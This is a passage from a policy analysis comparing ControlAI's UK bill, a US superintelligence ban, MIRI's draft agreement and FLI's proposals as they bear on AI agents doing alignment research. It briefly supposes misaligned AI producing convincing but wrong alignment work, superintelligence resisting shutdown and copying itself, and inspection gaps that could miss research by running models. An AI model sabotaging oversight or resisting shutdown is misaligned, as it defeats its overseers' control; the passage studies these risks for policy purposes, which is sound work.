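Section 22 and the sections after it contain no exemption for research of any kind. Section 22 extends liability to individuals who take part in another person's offence, so an engineer who set up the honesty agents could be guilty along with the laboratory. It also contains the draft's one general defence. Individuals must show that they did not intend to take part in activities that might amount to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. This may protect an engineer whom the laboratory misled about the project, but it would not protect a researcher who knew exactly what the agents were doing, even if the researcher thought the work would make AI safer.

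Section 23 requires the government to set up a scheme for people who report accidental or unintended events. The scheme could help a laboratory whose agents started a new line of research without waiting for approval, if the laboratory had taken the prescribed precautions. The laboratory might not be guilty under section 14 anyway, since it didn't intend the agents to go ahead.

The parts of the draft that create the main offences bind the Crown, so government researchers studying the risks of advanced AI at the UK's AI Security Institute would need the same approvals as a company. The draft also requires suppliers of computing power to report customers they suspect of using it for an offence. A cloud company that noticed a customer's AI agents running their own alignment experiments might have to report that customer.

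Moving the project abroad would exempt it from the law only if nearly all of it moved. Work counts as taking place in the UK if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps happens there. The law could still apply to a research lead in London who managed agents on American servers.

### The September text and the government's response

ControlAI published the bill on September 7, 2026, the day before Alex Sobel presented it, as MLex reported in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Out-Law quotes the introduced bill's definition of superintelligence, which differs from the earlier draft's by one word, "capability" instead of "capabilities". Out-Law's outline of the offences, the controls on precursors and the duty to seek an international agreement also matches the draft. The outline doesn't mention automated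 research or material autonomy, so ControlAI could have changed section 6 after the draft.

Sobel's public case for the bill does little to explain section 6. In an article for PoliticsHome, he warned that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself, and he made much the same point in Parliament. Both times, he described self-improvement as something a finished superintelligence would do, whereas section 6 applies much earlier, to agents that laboratories already use.

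The government told Parliament in November 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and that existing rules already regulate AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But it doesn't think Sobel's bill is the "right approach". Figueiredo reports that it is exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Those measures might well not restrict automated AI research, in which case automated alignment research would also remain lawful.

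### The American bill

Miotti has also announced an American bill in a post listed on his profile, *The First American Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI Is Here*. He presumably means the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026. It is unclear how involved ControlAI was. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, whereas ControlAI's American campaign focuses on a global ban on superintelligence and doesn't support moratoriums on data centres.

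*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, mentions neither automated AI research nor safety research. The closest provision, reported in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), would ban AI systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to modify their own functions.

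This is a rule about what a system can do, like the Beijing red line, but without the condition about human approval. A laboratory may be barred from using an agent that can retrain itself or rewrite the code that controls it, even for a safety project in which people approve every step. An agent that can train other models but not change itself might be lawful. That would be odd, since building a stronger successor is at least as worrying as a model editing its own settings, and takes much the same skill.

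The American definition of superintelligence could also rule out the best research agents. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. ControlAI's British definition is much narrower, covering only systems that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the authorities. An agent good enough to run an alignment project alone could easily meet the American definition but fall well short of the British one.

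During the pause, laboratories would also have to stop developing the most advanced models, which presumably includes training them to be more honest. The new department could write rules that allow safety research. Developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and gives it little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill's supporters include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, so at least some people who work on AI safety accept the restrictions.

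### ControlAI's view of automated alignment

In October 2024, Miotti, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour published *The Compendium*, which explains why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. Miotti's interview about *A Narrow Path* is more relevant to whether AI could help prevent that. His criticisms of current methods make automated alignment research seem unlikely to succeed, though he did not make a separate case against it.

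Miotti compared training on human feedback to raising an animal you don't understand, giving it candy when it behaves well and the stick when it doesn't. Such training reveals little about what the model has learned or how it will act in new situations. He added that the method fails to deal with AI systems improving other AI systems, because each generation would differ from the last. If he is right, a laboratory that puts a model trained this way in charge of alignment research is trusting it to solve a problem that its own training has not solved.

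He wants a science of intelligence first. Engineers can calculate how many cars a bridge will hold before they build it, but AI developers often discover what a model can do months after releasing it. He thinks researchers could learn to measure intelligence through patient experiment, much as earlier scientists did with temperature. The plan allows 20 years for this and for building the institutions to govern AI. That timetable makes agents that could do ten years of alignment research in one much less necessary.

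Miotti also doubts that a technical solution would be enough, because a company that learned to control superintelligence would still have no way to stop its competitors from releasing an uncontrolled one. In a later comment, he called a globally enforced ban "the precondition for ever doing a 'safe ASI' plan". He was not sure that ControlAI would ever want to work on such a plan. OpenAI, by contrast, hopes that automated researchers will help solve alignment while it continues to build more capable systems.

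Several provisions of the bill closely match Miotti's views. A company can't defend itself by pointing to a voluntary safety code, and Miotti thinks competition makes voluntary restraint unreliable. A court weighing recklessness gives no credit for methods of managing a superintelligence, and he doesn't think anyone has such a method. The bill's concept of material autonomy puts into legal terms his concern about delegating too much to machines that people don't understand.

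The approval rule fits less well, because if people understand these systems as poorly as Miotti says, a researcher who approves an agent's plan may have little idea what she is approving. The rule makes more sense as a way to slow the work down. The *Critique* quotes *A Narrow Path* as saying that any feedback loop between AI systems should stay "slow and supervisable", and agents that have to wait for a person at every material stage can't work much faster than that person can read.

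Slowing alignment research is acceptable if everyone stops building superintelligence, but the UK bill couldn't make that happen by itself. It would require the government to seek a worldwide ban, but its own offences would take effect without one, three months after the bill became law and once the Home Secretary had made the regulations. British alignment researchers would then have to approve each stage of their agents' work, while laboratories abroad could keep using self-directed agents to make AI more capable.

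## Capability gain as the test, whoever does the work: MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 restricts training and research that would bring AI closer to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, whether a person or an AI does the work. It would not let a company invent a much better way to train AI, even if a mathematician worked the method out alone on paper. Section 6 of ControlAI's bill would allow that research as long as people directed it.

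MIRI fears the same loop as ControlAI, but Scher and colleagues want to stop it earlier, by halting progress before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research. If the halt succeeded, nobody would need a rule about what such a system may do, and none of the draft's fifteen articles contains one.

The United States and China would lead the coalition that runs the agreement and be the first members of its Executive Council, where either could block a decision. A Coalition Technical Body would set the detailed limits and coordinate inspections. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much more progress would produce superintelligence, governments would also have to prevent activities that "materially advance" toward it.

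### The training thresholds

The draft's main limits are on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The draft sets a stricter limit on post-training, which is further training of an existing model.

| Size of the training run | New model | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
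| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could lawfully train an equally capable model from scratch in the same way. MIRI's drafters would have preferred to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* bases its choice of limits on the same uncertainty.

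In the honesty experiment, the agents could test their ideas on a small copy of the model without asking anyone. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory has. The laboratory running the experiment could not train its next full-sized model, however honest that model would be, but it could apply the fix to an existing model within the post-training limit.

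For a training run above 10²² FLOP, the laboratory would have to hand over all its training code, give supervised access to the data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors could approve only techniques on a whitelist that the Technical Body maintains. A new way to train for honesty would have to get onto the list first, which seems a serious obstacle for a field that still needs new methods. AI agents also couldn't redesign a run halfway through, because operators could make only small changes that the Technical Body had approved in advance.

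A safety motive does not excuse a developer that exceeds the limits without authorisation. The draft assumes that such a developer is trying to build superintelligence. Governments would set the penalties for people and companies. As a last resort, members of the agreement could take military action against facilities where someone is working toward superintelligence. An alignment laboratory is an unlikely target, but it would have good reason to stay well below the limits.

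### Restricted research

Limits on computation stop working if researchers keep finding ways to do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. In December 2025, MIRI's governance team published an analysis suggesting that the rate for developers catching up with the leaders might be as high as 60-fold a year, which would cut the four years to about fourteen months. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

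Article VIII therefore restricts research as well. It covers new training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or dramatically reduce the computation needed. It also covers better designs for AI chips, better ways to make them, and ways of spreading training across many sites to escape monitoring.

These restrictions apply to experiments of any size. Unlike the Beijing red line, they would cover an agent's search on weak models for better training methods if the search were likely to produce a significant advance.

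A division of the Technical Body would sort restricted research into two classes, Controlled Research and Banned Research. Researchers could continue with Controlled Research if their government monitored it and made it available for international review. Nobody could do, fund, teach or publish Banned Research, or supply chips for it. The draft has no test for deciding which class a project belongs in, and the division could move the boundary later, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Researchers could ask the division for a ruling before they started.

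The honesty experiment would probably not count as restricted research. A method that stops a model from bluffing may make it more useful, but that is far from a significant step toward superintelligence. If the method made the model's answers more accurate in general, the division might well take an interest, but it would have no reason to care whether agents or people had designed the experiment. Under MIRI's draft, self-directed agents could work for three weeks without anyone approving a stage, which could lead to a life sentence under ControlAI's bill.

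Alignment teams would still have some trouble with Article VIII, because they can't always tell in advance what they will find. Agents that set out to reduce bluffing might discover a way to train any model with a tenth of the computation. The draft requires governments to provide secure channels for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries. The team would presumably have to report the discovery and keep it secret, along with any findings about honesty that depended on it.

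The draft also suggests embedding American and Chinese auditors in organisations that used to do AI research, and in projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted work. These could include teams at the large AI companies.

### Better prompts for old models

The draft treats changes to a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, differently from changes to how people use the model. Article II defines "methods used to create frontier models" to include training algorithms and the selection or generation of training data, but leaves out methods that don't alter the parameters, such as prompting. A laboratory could therefore make an existing model a more capable research agent without further training, by writing better instructions for it or building better software around it.

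This freedom is less secure than it looks, because Article VIII no longer uses the phrase that Article II defines. The drafters seem to have reworded the research ban without updating the definition. "Methods for training" would not normally include prompting, so prompting should still be allowed. But the commentary on Article VIII extends the ban to improved algorithms for inference, which means running a finished model. A new way of getting several copies of a model to check one another's reasoning could be called either a prompting method or an inference algorithm, so the ban might cover it.

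In MIRI's draft agreement, the Technical Body is meant to watch for new prompts that make an old model much better at something important, so that it can adjust the limits. Lower training thresholds would prevent people from building more models of that kind, but would not affect the old model, which would already be running.

### Safety evaluations and the missing exemption

Article IV comes closest to exempting safety research. The Technical Body may authorise carve-outs for "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and other activities that its director considers safe. A carve-out could allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or make approval the normal outcome for a smaller one.

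This power is discretionary, so a laboratory would have no right to an exemption. The honesty experiment changes a model rather than testing one, so it would not count as an evaluation. The laboratory would have to persuade the director that its project was one of the "other activities", and the United States and China could each veto the decision. MIRI's informal summary describes the power a little more generously, as covering training "for narrow safety or medical purposes". A negotiator who wanted to protect alignment research could start from that phrase, but it does not come from the draft itself.

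A carve-out under Article IV also applies only to the limits on training, and Article VIII contains no similar power to exempt research. Article VIII does permit and encourage work on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, but alignment research on a general-purpose model is hardly that kind of application. A safety team whose method counted as Banned Research would have to persuade the Technical Body to change what the category covers.

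None of the report's four appendices exempts alignment research. The first contains the agreement and its commentary. The second lists steps governments could take now, including paying for safety research. The third describes a possible path to the agreement in six stages, and the fourth explains how to find the world's AI chips. In the fifth stage of that path, with the halt in force, the world works on the problems that stand in the way of safe superintelligence, probably including alignment. The drafters evidently expected a great deal of alignment research to take place during the halt. They may have thought it needed no exemption because a rule against capability gains would still allow most of it.

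### The earlier treaty draft

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the agreement, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It contains the same three training thresholds, but its research ban is much broader and would have allowed less safety research.

Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft agreement counts a new training method as restricted research if it would improve a model's capabilities or the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use". The improvement doesn't have to be significant or lead toward superintelligence. The honesty experiment would be much more likely to be restricted under this wording, since a model that admits its mistakes wastes less of its users' time and is arguably more efficient to use. The new agency in charge could still classify the work as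 Controlled and let it continue under monitoring.

The earlier article also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. That could have affected researchers who think neural networks will never be safe and want to replace them with a design people can understand. The November draft restricts such work only if it would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification.

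The November draft is stricter on training than the earlier version, which had no whitelist of techniques and let a laboratory go ahead with a medium-sized run if the agency hadn't replied or asked for more time within 30 days. But it makes carve-outs easier to get. The Technical Body can grant them unless a council member objects, whereas the earlier version required a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member council.

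If Anyone Builds It also invited governments to contribute voluntarily to a fund for research on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This was the only provision in either draft agreement that mentioned alignment research by name, and MIRI dropped it in November. The later draft relies much more on national governments and less on a central agency, so MIRI may simply have dropped the fund along with the agency that would have run it.

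### Why existing models stay in use

Both drafts let people keep running existing models. Developers have openly released the parameters of many of these models, so the drafters didn't think it feasible to stop people from using them. Continued use is also an incentive to join, since only members could keep large clusters of AI chips, which they would have to house in monitored facilities.

Inspectors at those facilities would mainly check that nobody was training a new model, because that is relatively easy to detect. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow cables could answer users' questions but not train a model. Inspectors would find it much harder to check what a running model is being asked to do. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the earlier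 version, Scher (2025) acknowledged the problem of telling harmless AI activity from dangerous activity.

In August 2025, the drafters thought this was tolerable because existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running. But they warned that if capabilities kept rising before an agreement took effect, monitoring would become more difficult and expensive, and perhaps impossible.

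Capabilities did keep rising, and a year later agents were doing a substantial part of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic. IFP, an American think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of the companies.

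The assumption of August 2025 has therefore probably failed. In MIRI's report, Scher and colleagues write that if an AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new models. Their framework concentrates on training, and they say controls on use would be more invasive.

Enforcement of Article VIII has a related weakness because it depends on watching people. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider this practical partly because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research. If AI agents have those skills too, a company with no AI researchers could ask an existing model to invent a better training algorithm. That would breach Article VIII whether a person or a model did the work,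 but an inspection of the company's chips that looked only for training would miss it, and inspectors would have no researchers to interview.

The lack of controls on how existing models are used currently benefits automated alignment research. Agents running on those models could study honesty for months without any inspector needing to know. If MIRI added controls on use, these agents would be among the first to attract inspectors' attention, because their work would look much like banned research. An inspector would have to read the work to tell the difference. A simpler rule would bar the strongest models from all AI research, but it would also end most automated alignment research.

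### Whether MIRI has revised the draft

MIRI doesn't appear to have changed the agreement in response. The version that Scher and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference repeats the case for concentrating on training, and MIRI's summary keeps the same thresholds and contains nothing about stronger controls on research by existing models. As of early September 2026, the governance team's blog listed projects on verifying that chips are not being used for training, but no new draft of the agreement.

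In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026), one of the team's fellows, examined the related problem of whether developers could get around the thresholds by having a small model use more compute when it answers. The views are his own and not necessarily MIRI's.

He found that longer thinking helps only up to a point. On a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP could match models trained with ten times as much, but they needed 1.6 million tokens (fragments of text), while the larger models needed about 111,000. That is roughly fourteen times as many, although he gives a figure equivalent to about 25 times. He concludes that training thresholds remain useful.

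Ruiloba Portilla is more worried that models could write high-quality training data for their successors. Each new model could then be better than the last without using more computation in training. He couldn't observe whether laboratories were doing this, but the cost of producing the data is falling quickly. By his estimate, the price of running a standard set of AI tests falls about 73-fold a year. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would see the training data for any run above 10²² FLOP and could object if it came from a new technique, but they wouldn't review the data for runs below that level.

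His analysis doesn't settle whether the August 2025 assumption still holds. He measured how much better models answer test questions when they think for longer, but the assumption was about whether running them could advance superintelligence, for example by producing better algorithms. A model that scores only slightly higher with more thinking time could still discover a training method that saves a great deal of computation.

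### Two arguments against relying on automated alignment

Scher and colleagues discuss automated alignment research when they explain why the halt might have to last for decades. One objection is that AI systems could solve alignment quickly, so a short pause would be enough. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to automate alignment research and later disbanded it. Automated alignment is also a main focus of Anthropic's alignment researchers.

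In reply, Scher and colleagues accept that the plan "might work" if the companies had a detailed version of it and were much more careful than the field is today. They add that the companies have not published such a plan, and that relying on it would be "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". They give two brief reasons.

One concern is that the first AIs to match people across the board may not be able to work out quickly how to align something much smarter than themselves. A more capable system would have a better chance, but building it would carry more of the risk that the research is supposed to remove. The plan therefore works only if some level of capability is high enough to solve the problem and low enough to be safe. Scher and colleagues leave open whether such a level exists, but argue that nobody should be very confident of finding it.

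The other reason is that the early systems might not do the job honestly. Aligned systems would try to help, and people might still get useful work out of misaligned ones through safeguards that limit the damage they can do, an approach known as AI control. Scher and colleagues think that alignment and successful control are both unlikely, and that it would be hard to have justified confidence in at least one of them holding. A misaligned system could produce alignment work that looked convincing but was wrong, and the people checking it would be relying on the system because they couldn't do the work themselves.

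These are arguments against continuing to build stronger AI in the hope that it will make itself safe. They are much weaker against using existing models for alignment research during a halt. The laboratory would not need to create a more dangerous system to do the work, and if today's agents proved too weak, it would lose only some time and computing. The results could still be sabotaged or mistaken, but people would have years to check them instead of months. MIRI can therefore consistently reject automated alignment as a reason for a short pause and propose an agreement that leaves much of it lawful.

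Yudkowsky and Soares take a more confident position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues, in Scher and colleagues' summary, that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. That doesn't strictly exclude help from AI, since automated researchers might provide a better understanding. But developers would have to build those researchers with current techniques, so the book's view gives little reason to trust such researchers with the most important part of the problem. The treaty draft that accompanied the book fits this view fairly well. It offers money for alignment research and places much broader restrictions on making AI more capable.

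The halt would also limit what automated alignment research could achieve. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, when people could no longer recover from a failure. Researchers could study existing models and train small new ones, but they couldn't test their methods on anything much more capable. Even if a method kept every available model honest, they wouldn't know whether it would work on a superintelligence.

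### When the halt would end

The agreement has no expiry date, and its articles contain no conditions for lifting the restrictions. The Executive Council would have to agree unanimously to amend it, so the United States or China alone could keep the halt in place. The coalition would hold a review conference every three years.

In the main report, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for resuming development, though they regard the details as open to debate. Alignment researchers should have a record of several years of solving problems in their field, and there should be an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Governments should have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. Development would resume in a cautious project under global monitoring.

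Agents could help to meet the conditions on alignment, and the report does not require people to do the research themselves. But however fast the agents work, they could not shorten the required track record of several years, and experts would need time to understand the results before agreeing on them. Scher and colleagues think the halt could last for decades. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be long enough. They expect world leaders to want at least several more years to prepare for misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power, even if someone solved alignment quickly.

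## Superintelligence and autonomy as the test: the Future of Life Institute

MIRI's draft agreement omits the conditions for ending its halt, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) includes its own in its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 22, 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. It has more than 71,000 signatures.

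FLI's president and chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, had published a much more detailed plan seven months earlier. It would limit computation, make companies liable for the most dangerous systems and still allow a class of AI he calls tools. The statement adopts none of this, so signing it does not mean endorsing his limits.

### What the one-sentence ban leaves open

The text above the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Neither the agents in the honesty experiment nor the model they retrain would have to be that capable. On a plain reading, the ban does not cover the experiment, even if the agents choose every step themselves. It also would not cover agents that make a model better at coding, since it has no rule on self-improvement.

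The signatories did not specify how scientists should obtain the safety knowledge they are supposed to agree on. People could do the research, or AI agents could do nearly all of it. A legislature could allow or forbid this use of AI agents without contradicting the sentence.

A regulator who read "development" more strictly could call alignment research an early stage of it, if a company automates that research because it wants to build superintelligence afterwards. But the ban can end only once scientists know how to build superintelligence safely, so somebody has to work that out while the ban is in force. A regulator would find it harder to decide how capable a model to let researchers build in order to study its safety.

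AI agents could supply evidence for a scientific consensus, but such a consensus ordinarily means agreement among human scientists, who would have to understand the evidence well enough to be convinced by it. Agents can't supply public buy-in.

### FLI's calls in 2026

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) addressed self-improvement directly the following year in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of a January meeting in New Orleans. FLI holds the copyright and signed the preamble. Its endorsers, including Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, agree only with the "spirit" of the declaration's principles, so the exact wording is better evidence of FLI's position than of theirs.

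Under one principle, AI systems "must not be designed so that they can" copy themselves, "autonomously self-improve", resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The declaration neither exempts nor forbids safety research by name. Read literally, the principle doesn't cover an agent that retrains a different model, because that agent isn't improving itself. It probably also doesn't cover an agent that needs a person's permission to start a training run. It would prohibit the honesty agents if the laboratory built them to retrain the model they run on and let them do so without being asked.

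Another principle requires highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious" to undergo independent review before development, and reviewers could prohibit a system. A laboratory would presumably have to submit self-directed alignment agents to this review, so the declaration seems to permit them only if they pass.

The declaration also repeats the ban on superintelligence, but scientists must now agree that it "can" be done safely, where the 2025 statement has "will". The change may be accidental, but it matters for automated alignment. If agents discovered a reliable method, that might be enough to show that someone can build superintelligence safely, but not that the companies will use the method. Both texts set the same condition of public buy-in, without specifying how much support is needed. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports a March 2026 poll of 1,004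 likely American voters in which 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe.

FLI's demands became stronger between June and September 2026. In June, Aguirre spoke of a pause or slowdown in "certain developmental pathways" (Future of Life Institute, *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause*, 2026). By September 24, he wanted every country to stop companies from developing "the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement" (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). He also asked for licensing rules that require companies to guarantee a system's safety before they develop it and again before they release it. He made no exception for a company that wants to train a more honest model. He said people can build "controllable AI tools that drive scientific discovery", but did not mention alignment.

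On September 28, Brakel, FLI's policy director, made a milder demand, for limits until the safety research is done, and credited it to Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. FLI also signed the September statement drafted by CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect. Its drafters want developers to show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements even when used only inside the company. That would cover internal research agents, including those that work on alignment.

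The scope of a halt depends on what FLI counts as recursive self-improvement, and it uses the term loosely. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published on November 18, uses it to mean "AI that can build itself". In it, Aguirre warns against letting AI systems "autonomously improve themselves or build their own successors". Building successors would include agents that train another model, and the March declaration does not clearly cover them.

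The same article describes Anthropic's current practice as a recursive loop "in full swing", citing, among other evidence, the company's disclosure that Claude writes over 90% of its own code. If that is already recursive self-improvement, a halt would stop a lot of work that people direct, and it would be hard to exempt the honesty experiment. This description shouldn't be given much weight, since FLI was arguing against Anthropic ahead of the company's stock-market listing and wasn't drafting a law.

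FLI seems to know that the boundary is missing. In August it became a partner in a project on governing AI systems that improve themselves, which has an $875,000 grant. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concedes that there are "no agreed-upon signals" for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. The project is meant to produce guidance for developing these systems safely, which fits Brakel's temporary limit more easily than Aguirre's halt.

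### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) locates the danger in systems that combine autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a chatbot that only answers questions may be general and very capable but is passive. Aguirre reserves "full AGI" for a system that can do essentially everything the best human experts can, without help. He wants governments to prohibit full AGI and superintelligence, and to regulate weaker systems more strictly the closer they come to full AGI.

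*Keep the Future Human* sets out its rules in the chapter *How to not build AGI*. A developer whose system is highly autonomous, general and capable would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody proves carelessness. In some cases executives would be criminally liable. The developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that the system is weak, narrow or passive, or by giving sufficient guarantees that people can control it. A judge could halt training or use that endangers the public. In time, an agency would license powerful systems and require quantitative guarantees for the most capable ones before development.

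A company's purpose makes no difference to any of these provisions, and the chapter contains no exemption for safety research.

Aguirre adds two limits on computation as a backstop. The first caps the total computation that goes into any model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP, which was more than any developer had used when he wrote and is a thousand times the level above which MIRI would ban training. The second limits a running system to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. He would adjust these initial figures as necessary.

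The speed limit is more relevant to automated research because it applies to a whole system of connected models. A team of agents that share their results would presumably count as one system. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person, so the limit would allow 10,000 to 100,000 such models to run together at that speed. Models that reason at length need far more computation. By his rough estimate, OpenAI's o3 used about 10²⁰ FLOP per second to match human speed on a set of abstract puzzles, which would reach the limit with a single model.

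A university team would be very unlikely to reach either limit. Judging by Aguirre's conversion for Nvidia's H100 chips, 10²⁰ FLOP per second is the output of roughly 100,000 of them. A leading laboratory might reach that rate if it put a large part of its computing into one group of alignment agents, and it would then have to slow the agents down.

Aguirre expects that the caps will have to be lowered as algorithms improve. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given result fell 2.5-fold each year. If the same held for the strongest models, a result that now takes 10²⁷ FLOP of training would take about 10²⁵ in five years, the level at which he would require only a report. Lower caps would block dangerous systems for longer, but they would also restrict the models available for alignment research.

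### Self-improvement in Aguirre's plan

Aguirre describes AI's role in its own development as a cycle with several stages. One is "human-led research with AI assistance", which he found already under way across the major laboratories. In later stages, AI systems generate training data, write their own tools and work out better ways to organise themselves in groups. In the final stage, AGI or superintelligent systems improve themselves autonomously, which he considered not yet possible in March 2025.

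He describes the stages without attaching a rule to each. He writes that a runaway to superintelligence must be prohibited, and adds in a footnote that it would be "wise to forbid" several kinds of intrinsically dangerous AI, including systems "that can autonomously self-improve". Human-led research with AI assistance seems to stay lawful, since he places it at the opposite end of the cycle from autonomous self-improvement. It is uncertain whether the stages in between would be allowed. If agents write training data that makes the next model more honest, they have helped improve AI, but a person may still have decided to use the data.

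In another footnote, Aguirre says he would "also endorse" ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, though he thinks it would take more political will than his own plan. *A Narrow Path*'s ban on AI improving AI would probably rule out the honesty experiment, but his endorsement is weak evidence that he wants a rule that strict. He doesn't praise any particular condition, and he describes the plan mainly as a way to put all frontier development under one international body.

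### From research tool to research agent

Aguirre wants some AI development to continue. In the *Engineering the future* chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes to "build many other forms of AI". He prefers what he calls Tool AI, which supports human decisions and combines narrow AI, general models about as capable as people, and "guaranteed control". His examples include advanced coding assistants, "AI-powered research tools" and competent but narrow and controllable agents.

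A tool that helps with alignment under human direction appears to fit this description. Alignment isn't among his examples, but the definition doesn't depend on the research subject. A model that drafts test questions for a researcher to check is a research tool. A supervised agent that waits for approval at each stage probably fits too.

Aguirre's definition of a tool requires "guaranteed control". He considers today's general-purpose AI unpredictable in practice and even in principle, so it is doubtful whether any current language model meets the definition. Failing to meet it wouldn't make the research unlawful, because a general model that is only about as good as people, or that does little without instructions, would still be allowed, with lighter rules than a powerful autonomous one.

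Self-directed agents are different because they may have all three properties. An agent built on a strong language model is already general, and one that can do alignment research well is highly competent. Once it chooses the hypotheses and runs the experiments by itself for weeks, it is autonomous too. Aguirre treats autonomy as a spectrum and doesn't say how many decisions an agent may make before it counts as highly autonomous. The best guess is that the lighter rules stop applying to an agent when people no longer choose its steps and only read its results.

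Under Aguirre's proposal, a developer whose agent no longer qualified for the lighter rules would face strict liability for harm and, once the licensing system existed, would need a licence. The developer would not be committing a crime, though it could be under ControlAI's bill. Aguirre would prohibit the agent outright if it matched top experts at essentially all intellectual work or, going by his footnote, if it could improve itself without people.

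The liability would fall on those who create, provide or host a model, not on those who only use it. If a university rented alignment agents, the company that supplied them would therefore bear most of the legal risk. But if the agents trained a new model for the university, the university might itself count as a creator.

A laboratory could also argue that an agent that only studies alignment is narrow and deserves lighter treatment. The argument is not very strong, because studying a language model takes programming, statistics and a good understanding of people. Aguirre also suggests that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules, even if it is narrow and passive, because of what it could be used for. A regulator could easily apply that reasoning to AI research, since Aguirre thinks that AI as good at AI research as humans would likely set off a runaway in capability.

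### Aguirre's doubts about alignment

Aguirre is pessimistic about the research these agents would be doing. He argues that developers can train a model to say the right things, but as for making AI care about what people want, "at a deep level we have no idea how to do it". He compares a model trained this way to a psychopath who knows how he is supposed to behave and does so when it suits him. He thinks existing alignment methods work to some degree but are shallow and fairly easy to get around.

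If the honesty agents got a model to bluff less often, Aguirre would presumably accept this as evidence of how the model behaves, but not of whether it values honesty. His doubt also applies to the agents themselves, because if nobody can tell from the outside whether a system cares about its task, that includes whether an alignment agent wants its fix to work.

He comes close to this point when he discusses superhuman advice. He writes that people who take advice from a much more powerful system cannot properly understand its reasons or be sure it wouldn't argue just as convincingly for a different decision. A system that assures people its successor is safe is giving this kind of advice, although he wasn't writing about alignment research. The objection is much weaker against a tool whose work a researcher can check.

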